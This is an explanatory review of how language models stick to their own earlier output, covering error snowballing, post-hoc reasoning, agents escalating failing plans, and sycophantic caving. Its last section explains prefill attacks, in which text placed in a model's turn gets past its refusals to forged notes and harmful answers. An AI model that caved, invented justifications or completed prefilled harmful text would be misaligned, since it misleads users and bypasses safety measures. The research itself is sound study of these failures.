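# Commitment and consistency pressure in language models: do several failures share one cause?

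## What is commitment pressure?

Commitment pressure is the rise in the probability that a language model continues in line with something it has already written, beyond what the evidence for it warrants. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. These models tend to stick to their own earlier output even when it is wrong. One hypothesis is that this tendency causes several different-looking failures: a model finishes a harmful answer that someone else began, defends a mistake it adopted from a user, writes reasoning to support an answer it already had, or continues with a plan that is not working. Whether the hypothesis is true is an open question, but if it is, one remedy might work for all of these failures.

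### How a language model writes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the context, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred such rounds. The probability of a whole reply $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to a prompt $c$ is therefore a product,

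$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

in which each factor depends on all the tokens before it. Every output becomes an input. The ordinary procedure also has no eraser: a model can write that its last sentence was wrong, but the wrong sentence stays in the context next to the correction. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, start from this fact in their account of snowballing, in which an early error leads to further false statements that the model could recognise as false in isolation.

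A chat model works the same way on a transcript, which is one long string with special markers showing where each user and assistant turn begins. The model writes the assistant's turns, but nothing in the transcript proves who wrote the words in them. A developer who controls the transcript can write the opening of an assistant turn and let the model continue from there. Text that someone else places in the model's turn is called prefill. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, recommended it to developers for earlier models as a way to set the output format or keep a character consistent in role-play. In one example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a user asks for Claude's favourite colour. The developer begins the reply with a disclaimer and a pick, green, and stops at the word "because", so the model has to give reasons for a choice it did not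 make.

Prefill has become harder to use on commercial models. Anthropic did not offer it with extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons at length before replying. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it at all, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from a maker of agent software. People can still prefill downloadable models that they run on their own machines.

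Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The model does only a limited amount of calculation per token, so writing intermediate steps lets it solve problems that it could not solve without them. Developers also train the initial text predictor further with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. A reasoning model is one that has learned in this way to write extended reasoning before it answers.

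An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It writes a command, software runs it, the result goes into the context, and the model writes the next command. After an hour of work, the context may consist mostly of the agent's own earlier steps. Agents often judge those steps too. For example, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that write a change to a program and then review it themselves.

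### Four failures

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to forge a doctor's note, and the chatbot declines. The student tries again with a tool that allows prefill, typing the letterhead and first sentence of the note into the assistant's turn. The model then completes the note it had refused to write.

In another conversation, the model correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The user insists that it is Sydney, and the model apologises and agrees. This is caving, which means abandoning a correct answer after an objection that brings no new evidence. Caving is a form of sycophancy, the shifting of an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want, regardless of the evidence. The user then asks why Sydney became the capital, and the model explains that the founders wanted the government near a good harbour. This is doubling down, which means elaborating an error after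 accepting it. Only this second step looks like an excess of consistency, because in the first the model abandoned what it had written.

A shopper asks which of two phones to buy and wants the reasons before the verdict. The model carefully compares their cameras and batteries, then recommends the phone listed first. When the shopper reverses the order, the model writes an equally careful comparison and recommends the other phone. It doesn't mention the order in either comparison. This suggests post-hoc reasoning, which is written reasoning that a model produces after its internal processing has already determined the answer.

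In the last example, an agent has to rename ten thousand holiday photos by date. It writes a script, which fails on half the files, so it patches the script. Twenty attempts later it is still patching, although the photo program has a menu command that would do the job. When people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put into it, psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

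### Measuring the pressure

Each of these examples can be explained without commitment pressure. The agent may not know about the menu command, and the model may be bad at comparing phones. To demonstrate commitment pressure, researchers have to show that the earlier output itself caused the failure.

A commitment, in the sense that matters here, is a position, answer or course of action that a model's earlier output has already expressed. An experimenter can measure its pull by putting a question to a model, recording the answer, and then putting the same question again in one of three conditions. The earlier answer may be visible in the transcript as the model's own. The experimenter may have hidden it, for instance by replacing it with a blank. Or it may be visible but attributed to someone else, such as another model. In each condition the experimenter counts how often the second answer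 matches the first. Two differences are of interest:

$$\text{total effect} = P(\text{same} \mid \text{own, visible}) - P(\text{same} \mid \text{hidden})$$

$$\text{authorship effect} = P(\text{same} \mid \text{own, visible}) - P(\text{same} \mid \text{other's, visible})$$

In a hypothetical example, a model repeats its answer on 90% of questions when the answer is shown as its own, 70% when the answer is hidden, and 75% when the answer is attributed to another model. The total effect of showing the model its own answer is 20 percentage points. The authorship effect is the 15 points that disappear when the attribution changes. The other 5 points come from having an answer in the context, whoever gave it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared these three conditions in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*.

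The measure needs the hidden condition as a baseline. A model that cannot see its earlier answer will still repeat it most of the time, because it is the same model answering the same question. It will also change some answers, because the software picks tokens partly at random and small differences in the prompt shift the probabilities. A raw figure such as "the model kept its answer nine times in ten" is therefore almost useless as a measure of commitment unless we know how often the model would have repeated that answer without seeing it.

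Attributing the answer to another model can change how much evidence it provides. A second opinion is evidence, at least if the other model is competent and reached its view independently, while repeating one's own earlier guess, made from the same information, adds none. An ideal reasoner would therefore lean more towards the other model's answer than towards its own earlier one. Its authorship effect would be slightly negative, so even an effect of zero is a little suspicious.

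The experimenter also has to choose whether to attribute the text by saying who wrote it or by moving it from the assistant's turn to the user's. Khullar and colleagues call these explicit and implicit attribution. They test them separately, which is sensible because a model might respond to one and ignore the other.

This kind of editing is now harder on some commercial models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a rule that prevents customers from freely editing the context around a block of reasoning during a multi-turn conversation. The rule is meant to stop competitors from training on Claude's reasoning. It applies to new accounts on several recent models and to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic still supports legitimate changes through predefined adjustments, but an experimenter who wants to blank out or relabel an earlier answer has less freedom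 under this rule than on a downloadable model.

### When consistency becomes a fault

Consistency is usually desirable in a text. A detective should keep the same name from chapter to chapter, and a program should keep using the variable it defined at the top. In *Influence*, a book on persuasion first published in 1984, the psychologist Robert Cialdini argues that consistency is usually valued and adaptive in people too, and that life would be erratic without it. He says it does harm when people are consistent automatically, in situations where it is not sensible.

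In language models, commitment pressure is the part of the total effect that the earlier answer's value as evidence doesn't justify. If the model reached that answer after many pages of reasoning that have since been deleted from the context, it has good reason to trust the answer, so part of the effect is reasonable. If the answer was a quick guess from the question alone, seeing it again adds no evidence, and the whole effect is commitment pressure.

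If a model's first answers are mostly right, a habit of sticking to them raises its accuracy and looks like good judgement. The fault shows on questions where the first answer was wrong or where new evidence has come in since. A model can also make the opposite error and give up a correct answer, as in the Canberra example.

### Three things "committed" can mean

A model that people describe as committed to an answer may only be continuing text. A claim in the context makes agreeing text more probable, no matter who wrote the claim, because support usually follows a claim in the training text. If this is the whole explanation, the total effect is positive and the authorship effect is close to zero.

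Commitment pressure may also have a narrower meaning, that the model favours text because the text is its own. This requires only that the model treats the same words differently when they appear in the assistant's turn or under its own name, not that it has a self or takes pride in its work. This reading predicts a positive authorship effect. Prefill is an awkward case because the model didn't write the words, but they appear exactly where its own would.

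Both readings concern token commitments, which are present as text in the context, where later tokens can depend on them. The remaining reading concerns latent commitments, which arise before the model writes anything. As a model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and these may already encode the answer it will give several paragraphs later. Strictly speaking, this is not yet a commitment, because no output has expressed it. Nor is it a fault in itself. For example, there is nothing wrong with a model having the answer to two plus two before it writes out the steps. It becomes a problem when the written steps are mistaken for the reason the model gave that answer.

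The three-condition measure cannot detect a latent commitment. Even with the old answer blanked out, the model can reach the same internal state again from the question, so the rate of repeated answers would be high in every condition. Researchers have to look inside the model. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the final answer from activations recorded before the reasoning begins. It then steers those activations to see whether the answer changes.

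The strength of the common-cause hypothesis depends on which of these meanings is intended. If "committed" means that models continue text, all four failures share a cause, but so does everything else a language model writes, including correct answers and corrections of its own mistakes. To be informative, the claim would have to add something, for example that a model prone to one of the failures is prone to the others, or that training against one reduces the rest. The ownership reading is a stronger claim and easier to refute, because it implies an authorship effect in all four cases, and a clear absence in any one of them would count against it. The latent commitment reading fits the phone comparison well but the forged note badly. The model would have refused the note, so any commitment encoded in its activations before the prefill was presumably to refuse, and the prefilled text overrode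 it. On that reading, the failures would have at least two causes, which would work against each other in the case of the note.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

The terms "commitment" and "consistency" come from social psychology, where they describe people. In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), Leon Festinger argued that people strive for internal consistency. Isenberg and Brauer (2022) write in *Commitment and Consistency* that when someone points out a contradiction between a person's conduct and beliefs, the person tends to rationalise the conduct, sometimes by changing the beliefs to match it.

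Nearly two decades later Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, applied the idea to investment and reported that people who were personally responsible for a losing decision put more money into it afterwards. Attempts to repeat the study have not consistently found the effect. Białek and colleagues (2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects, and Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support. So the human effect is less certain than it sounds when someone describes an agent as escalating "as people do".

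One of Cialdini's main principles of persuasion is commitment and consistency, which holds that once people have taken a stand, they come under pressure from themselves and from others to act in line with it. His opening example is a racetrack study in which people were more confident in their horse just after betting on it than just before, though nothing about the horse had changed. Researchers call the corresponding pattern in language models choice-supportive bias, in which a model is more confident in an answer merely because the answer is shown to it as its own.

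All three traditions attribute the pattern to a motive. Festinger's subjects want to get rid of a contradiction, Staw's want to justify a decision, and Cialdini's want to be consistent and to appear so. The three-condition measure counts repeated answers and does not test for a motive. A program that had only learned the statistics of human writing could produce the same counts. Kumaran and colleagues write of a "drive" to maintain consistency, but they measured a shift in probabilities.

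The human theory makes predictions that can be compared with how language models behave. Cialdini, in an interview for Knowledge@W. P. Carey's *The gentle science of persuasion, part four* (2007), says a commitment is stronger when it is active, public and voluntary. The article cites an Israeli study in which 92% of residents who had earlier signed a petition for a recreation centre for the handicapped gave money to it, against just over half of those whom nobody had asked to sign. Isenberg and Brauer likewise report that commitments people feel forced into bind them less. A prefilled sentence is neither active nor voluntary, since someone else writes it and the model has no say in it, so under the human theory it should hardly bind the model at all.

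## Why would text prediction make errors persist?

Unlike the human theories, text prediction could explain commitment pressure without a motive. An error in the context is evidence about what kind of text this is, so a model that predicts text well assigns a higher probability to further errors. Because the software generates text from these predictions, the output is then more likely to contain them.

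### An error as evidence about the writer

Suppose that nine writers in ten are careful and make an error in 2% of their sentences, while the tenth is careless and makes one in 30%. A reader opens a document without knowing who wrote it. The chance that the first sentence contains an error is

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.048,$$

or 4.8%. The first sentence turns out to be wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer is the careless one rises from 10% to

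$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.30}{0.048} = 0.625,$$

and the predicted error rate for the next sentence is now

$$0.375 \times 0.02 + 0.625 \times 0.30 = 0.195,$$

or 19.5%. If the second sentence is wrong too, the reader can be 96% sure of the careless writer and should predict an error rate of 28.9%. The forecast never passes 30%, because no writer in the example is worse than that.

The forecast changed because the reader learned more about the writer, not because the writer got worse. Correct sentences lower the forecast, and ten in a row after a single error bring it down to 3.5%.

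Errors cluster in the training text because some authors know their subject and others don't. Training rewards any improvement in prediction, so a model can learn this pattern even though it has no list of writers and nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. A person can expect an error without making one, but a language model samples its output from its predictions, so expecting an error makes it more likely to write one.

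Inference about the writer explains why errors cluster, but not why the average error rate would climb as a text gets longer. If a perfect Bayesian predictor wrote thousands of documents by drawing from its own forecasts, about nine in ten would settle at an error rate of 2% and the rest at 30%, but the average over all the documents would stay at 4.8% from the first sentence to the last. For the average to climb, the model has to make errors that its forecast did not allow for, for instance because it is bad at arithmetic. Those errors also enter the context and count as evidence of carelessness. In the example, a history with more than about 11% errors pushes the forecast towards the careless writer in the long run, and a cleaner history pushes it towards the careful one.

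### Code and chess

Code is a good place to look for the effect because tests can show whether a program works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) studied Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Researchers told Codex to write correct code and gave it either good examples or subtly buggy ones to continue from. It wrote more bugs after the buggy examples, even though its output after the good ones showed it could do better.

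The researchers thought it unlikely that the bugs mattered much simply as strange input that confused the model, because they had chosen ordinary mistakes, such as counting one item too many, which are common in the public code that Codex learned from. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points to another pattern in the Codex results. Larger models wrote correct code more often after both correct and buggy examples, but the gap between the two grew with model size, as we would expect if larger models are better at detecting what kind of file they are in.

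The later study *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) checked which types of error a model added to a program and whether the same type was already there. The rate of new errors was 7 to 200 times higher, depending on the type, when the program already had an error of the same type. Yet most new errors appeared in programs without one. For example, only 8.6% of new unused variables came after an unused variable in the context. These are also correlations, and a messy file may simply be harder to continue.

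Chess offers a cleaner test because players have ratings. The model in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) learned only to predict the next character in game records, yet its activations encoded an estimate of the players' skill. The researchers then started games with twenty random moves, which look like very weak play. Adding a "high skill" direction to the activations raised the model's win rate from these positions by up to 2.6 times, so the model had been playing below its ability. The researchers tentatively suggest that it may have been predicting the moves of bad players.

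The chess model Maia-2 takes a player's rating as an input and is designed to predict that player's moves, including blunders. *Playing Dumb* (2026) tests whether giving Maia-2 a low rating changes how the model uses chess knowledge it still has.

### When the evidence is the model's own output

The reader in the example was right to update, because the errors came from the unknown writer. But when a model continues its own text, the software may have drawn a wrong token partly at random. In that case, the draw carries no information about any hidden writer, and the forecast should stay at 4.8%.

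*Shaking the foundations*, a theoretical report from 2021, describes this as a general fault in using predictors to act. It calls the fault delusion, meaning that a system mistakes its own actions for evidence about its task. Delusion arises only when a hidden factor influenced the actions in the training data. In principle, a system can avoid it by treating its own actions as interventions, which means learning from their consequences but not from the fact that it chose them.

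*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) demonstrates the fault in a toy experiment. An agent has to open a padlock with a 15-bit code, part of which changes from game to game. It learns from recordings of experts who know the code and always enter it correctly on the first try. The agent doesn't know the changing part, so it guesses. Because every code entered in the recordings was correct, the agent predicts that its guess has opened the lock, even when the guess is wrong. Further training on its own games, in which guesses often fail, reduced this error.

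The same thing could happen in conversation. A confident statement in the training text is usually some evidence that the statement is true, because its author probably had a reason to make it. When a model makes the same statement as a guess, it uses the same words without that reason.

### Exposure bias

Language models also get little practice in recovering from their own mistakes. In the usual form of training, the model predicts each token of an existing text from the true tokens before it, whatever it predicted earlier. If the text reads "Paris is the capital of France" and the model's best guess after "of" is "Spain", its next prediction still follows "France". When the model writes on its own, it has to continue from whatever it wrote, including a mistake like "Spain". This mismatch between the contexts in training and in use is called exposure bias.

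*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes the resets as a comfort zone. It adds that training on expert-written answers teaches the model to treat everything so far as correct. Small deviations then add up, since each one takes the model further from the kind of text it was trained on.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) trained a small model on texts written by a larger one and compared the small model's predictions on those texts with its predictions on its own texts. The difference grew with the length of the text. The larger model's predictions also drifted when it had to continue the small model's writing. Unfamiliar text seems to cause trouble even for a model that did not write it.

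Exposure bias and inference about the writer make nearly opposite assumptions about the training data. A model can infer from a bug that the writer is careless only if its training data contained many such bugs followed by more bugs. Exposure bias is worst when the data contained nothing like the mistake. A strange but correct context should therefore make the model's output worse through exposure bias alone. A common type of error should make it worse through inference, even if the model was trained extensively on its own output.

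Researchers have long known how to provide that practice. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces the idea from work on imitation learning in 2011 to current methods. In these methods, a small model writes the text and a stronger one supplies the right continuation at each point. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output. Exposure bias therefore describes a model trained only on text prediction better than it describes a modern reasoning model.

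### Answering first and explaining afterwards

Zhang and colleagues named exposure bias as the likely cause of snowballing. Their experiment shaped much of the later discussion, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it used the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested models on 1,500 yes-or-no questions that a model can't reliably answer in one step. A third asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. Another third asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the rest asked whether a list of twelve flights connected two cities. The correct answer was always yes for the primes and always no for the senators and flights. Supporting a wrong answer would therefore require a specific false claim, such as a factorisation of a prime number.

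GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of cases and ChatGPT in 98.40%. They therefore had to answer in a single token a question that takes many steps of calculation. GPT-4 got 83% of the answers wrong and ChatGPT 60%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685.

The researchers then asked the same model, in a new session, about the supporting claim alone, for instance whether 9677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models often knew enough to avoid the false claim, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Once "No" is in the context, a factorisation is by far the most likely kind of text to follow, and the model writes one.

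The comparison is weaker than it looks, because checking a claim is easier than producing one. Asking whether 13 divides a number tells the model which single division to do. For the prime numbers, the right answer to every such check was also "no", so a model that tended to say no would have done well. The design lacks a condition in which the same model writes an explanation without the wrong answer in its context.

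In a further test, the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the question so that the models reasoned before answering. Error rates fell to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. This fits the view that answering too early caused the errors, but reasoning also gave the models more room to calculate, which would help with or without commitment pressure. Snowballing also continued. Of the 58 errors that GPT-4 still made, 55 contained a false claim that it rejected in isolation, usually because an early mistake in the reasoning had led to later ones.

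### Errors in a long task

Over a long task, even a constant error rate looks like decline. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of all other steps, and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing $H$ steps without error is $p^H$. Setting this equal to a success rate $s$ gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At $p = 0.99$ and $s = 0.5$, $H$ is about 69, so a model that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of making a mistake within 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, $H$ is about 693. Showing that errors cause further errors requires finding more mistakes than a constant per-step accuracy would produce.

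Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task to test for this effect. The model receives a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it is given one word and must look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The main score measures whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake does not lower the score on every later turn.

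All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in this comparison, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate were constant, that would imply an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, well below its first-turn accuracy. Part of the reason for this gap is that the first turn is easier than the rest, since it adds a number to zero.

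Self-conditioning, a rise in the error rate caused by the model seeing its own earlier errors, can't explain this shortfall, because the context contains no errors until the model makes its first one. Something else must shorten the run before that point, such as the growing length of the context or the difficulty of keeping track of a total. Clustering of errors lengthens clean runs. In the example of the two writers, a text has an even chance of staying free of errors for about 30 sentences, compared with 15 if errors occurred independently at the same 4.8% rate. Self-conditioning can only appear after the first error, in the accuracy of later turns.

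The model's accuracy fell as the task went on. To separate two possible causes, the length of the context and the errors already in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, choosing what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history has no errors, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the context. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, while the length stays the same, the errors must be causing the further drop.

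Both effects were real. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a perfect history, and it fell steadily as the researchers put in more errors. Model size mattered for only one of them. The largest models in the test, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, so scale had largely cured the decline from length. They still got worse as the share of errors rose. (The effect vanished in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, and cutting the history short also reduced it.)

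This experiment is the best evidence that errors in a transcript cause more errors, because the researchers changed only the errors. It doesn't show an authorship effect, because the wrong answers were in the assistant's turns and Sinha and colleagues had no condition in which they belonged to someone else. It is also unclear why the effect happens. A history of wrong totals may suggest either a careless calculator or a different task, in which the number reported has little to do with the word received. The researchers compare the effect to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

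An error can also persist without causing any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger and number each entry. Without interference, the model made no counting error in 8,000 steps. Serval then added ten to one number in the model's earlier output. In all 20 runs, the model counted on from the wrong number and had not corrected it some twenty steps later. Each new number correctly followed the one before, so all of them would count as correct under Sinha and colleagues' scoring. The model was also following its instructions, which were to carry the count forward.

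Serval's results also support separating the effect of length from that of self-conditioning. The model had to flag repeated entries, and it made more mistakes after step 200. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind. On one of two machines, the rate went from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, though these are small numbers.

### Copying

Some results don't fit an explanation based on carelessness or lack of practice. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the assistant's earlier reply or as the user's suggestion. Performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, and the models often repeated the wrong answer they had seen. In tests on smaller models, performance fell by at least another 14% when the number of repeated mistakes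 rose from one to five.

For some problems, the wrong answer was a random whole number between 0 and 100. A model could probably learn little about the writer from such a number, except that the writer was wrong. Correct examples had a similar influence. After seeing one valid solution to a programming problem, the models tended to give the same solution again and tried fewer alternatives. A correct solution isn't evidence that the writer was careless, so the models must have a more general tendency to repeat what is already in the context.

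Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found signs of copying in the structure of models' answers. They showed eleven reasoning models incorrect draft solutions and told them to check each draft before writing a new solution. One task was the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so the researchers could count the changes needed to turn one solution into another. Solutions written after seeing a wrong draft resembled that draft more closely than solutions written without one.

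When models were given a wrong draft, their accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%, though the range was wide. On a set of ten hard competition problems, one wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18% and GPT-5's from 88.8% to 88.1%. On another set, GPT-5 lost about six points. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. In ordinary writing, a solution marked as wrong is usually followed by a better one, so a predictor that was only inferring what kind of text it was in should have recovered. The drafts came from a fixed group of models, and in most cases not from the model being tested, so an error can lower a model's accuracy even if the model did not make it.

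Errors do not always persist, however. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers inserted an error into a chain of thought that had led to a correct answer and had the model continue from there. In 45.3% of cases, the model still reached the right answer without addressing the error. It openly corrected the error in 26.9%, and the error led to a wrong answer in the remaining 27.8%. The last figure depends on how the cases are classified, and simpler rules put it at 43.0%.

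### Do larger models snowball faster?

If errors persist because models predict text well, the problem might be worse in better predictors. Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that it is. He had models of various sizes write long factual answers, and used Claude with web search to mark each claim as supported or unsupported. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely.

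The trend is less dramatic in the rates behind these ratios. In the smallest model, the risk rose from 74% after a supported claim to 80% after an unsupported one. In the next three sizes it rose from 48% to 68%, from 39% to 60% and from 29% to 50%. The increase was 6 points in the smallest model and 20 or 21 points in the others. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the ratio grows almost entirely because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim. The smallest model's ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, because its risk was already 74% after a supported claim.

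The same problem affects the headline claim that larger models are less reliable. Chakrabarti measures how much the error rate rises between the start and end of an answer, as a percentage of the rate at the start. On LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual questions, this relative rise is 13.9% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 152.8% for the largest. But the largest model starts from a much lower rate. Multiplying the starting rate by one plus the relative rise gives the rate at the end:

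| Qwen3 model (billions of parameters) | Error rate at start | Relative rise | Error rate at end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.7 | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| 4 | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| 8 | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14 | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32 | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

The end rates are approximate, because Chakrabarti estimated the starting rates and the rises with different statistical models. But the largest model clearly makes fewer errors at the end of an answer than the smallest makes at the beginning, so a reader would be better off with the largest model throughout. The error rate rises by the most percentage points in the 4-billion model.

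His other two benchmarks support his thesis better. On questions about people and things that users had asked chatbots about, the same calculation shows the smallest Qwen3 model's error rate rising from 89% at the start of an answer to 92% at the end. The largest model's rose from 45% to 85%, so it lost most of its advantage. The 14-billion-parameter model ended at 70%, lower than the 32-billion one. On biographies, the largest model's error rate rose by about 32 points and the smallest model's by less than 2, although the smallest model started at 97% and had hardly any room to get worse. Larger models therefore do lose accuracy over a long answer, sometimes a lot.

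Earlier errors may not cause that loss. Biographies tend to begin with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones, so a model that follows this order will make more errors later on, whatever it wrote before. The comparison of neighbouring claims has a similar weakness. Chakrabarti restricted it to answers containing both supported and unsupported claims, which excludes topics on which the model gets everything wrong, but difficult facts can still cluster within one answer.

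He also tried an intervention, for which he needed a stronger model as a reference. For every candidate token $x$, he compared the probabilities that the two models assign,

$$\delta(x) = \log p_{\text{model}}(x) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x),$$

and called the spread of these differences risk. At points where the reference strongly favoured a token that the model underrated, he adjusted the model's probabilities to reduce the spread while keeping the average difference the same. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74% in six models from three families. This shows that the choice of tokens at such points matters for what follows. It doesn't isolate the effect of an earlier false claim, because the intervention leaves that claim in place and changes how the model continues. Chakrabarti also picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and describes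 the outcome as an upper limit.

In another test, he applied the adjustment only between two neighbouring false claims and reported that it prevented 21 to 60% of the second ones. He had selected these cases because the second claim was false, so the rate of false second claims without the adjustment was 100% by construction. Almost any disturbance that made the model write something else would have lowered that rate.

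The measure of risk records disagreement with the reference, usually a larger model from the same family, rather than error. If both models learned the same misconception, $\delta$ is close to zero and the false claim looks safe. A second reference from another family, DeepSeek-V3, gave broadly similar results for how long the disagreement lasts after a false claim. The ratios of 1.08 to 1.71 and the error rates in the table depend only on Claude's judgement of each claim, not on the reference. Chakrabarti did not check those judgements against human raters.

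## Why does a model finish an answer it would have refused to start?

Safety training mostly changes how a chat model begins an answer. When the model declined to forge a doctor's note, it was choosing its own first few words. Once the student had typed the start of the note for it, the model only had to continue it, and safety training had hardly changed its predictions that far into an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues named this problem shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024).

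### The first few tokens

A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text and will often answer a harmful request. Developers then train it on examples of refusals and reward it for refusing. The refusals it learns are very uniform. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests.

That habit is enough to make a model look safe. The probability of a harmful answer $h_1, \dots, h_n$ to a request $x$ is the product

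$$P(h_1, \dots, h_n \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_2, \dots, h_n \mid x, h_1),$$

and training can make it tiny by shrinking the first factor alone. Suppose a base model gives the first token of the harmful answer a probability of 50%, and training cuts that to one in a million. The model will then almost never write the answer, even if the second factor is the same as before. Prefill puts $h_1$ into the context, so the first factor no longer matters and only the second, which training never touched, stands in the way.

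To see whether real models work like this, Qi and colleagues compared two chat models with the base models they came from. They took a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests and had both models predict every token of it from the tokens before. At each position $k$ they calculated the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}.$$

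The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the divergence is zero when the two models make the same prediction. For both Llama and Google's Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

Part of that decline may be unrelated to safety. A longer partial answer narrows what can plausibly come next, so any two competent models might agree more towards the end. A second experiment, in which the researchers gave the base models the opening words of a refusal and let them continue, is harder to dismiss. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. These models had no safety training, but their training data contained enough refusals for them to learn how to continue one.

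Harmful openings had the opposite effect on the chat model. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers without prefill, but it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when its turn already contained five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when it contained forty. The first five tokens therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the increase seen with forty.

The model can also write the opening itself. When the researchers varied the settings that control how randomly the software picks tokens, the model sometimes started its answer differently by chance, and they obtained harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests.

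The first tokens of an answer also matter when further training makes a model unsafe. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples raised its share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, applied mainly to the first five tokens, the share rose to only 4.6%.

### Deeper into the answer

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer prefills. Well-behaved models rarely write long harmful answers, so the researchers generated them with a GPT model they had deliberately misaligned. They put up to the first 2,500 tokens of such an answer into the tested model's turn, then searched its next 50 tokens for a refusal.

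Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, refused less than a quarter of the time on one set of requests after a 100-token prefill. Across four sets, its refusal rate fell to roughly 0 to 15% as the prefill grew towards 2,500 tokens. The researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. They counted a response as not refusing if it changed the subject or refused only after the fiftieth token, so the share of harmful continuations may be somewhat lower than these rates imply.

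The researchers then signalled the start of a new assistant turn, which in downloadable models meant inserting the special tokens that normally mark one. The models often refused to continue, even though the harmful text remained in the context as the assistant's own words. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate returned to 90% or more at every depth.

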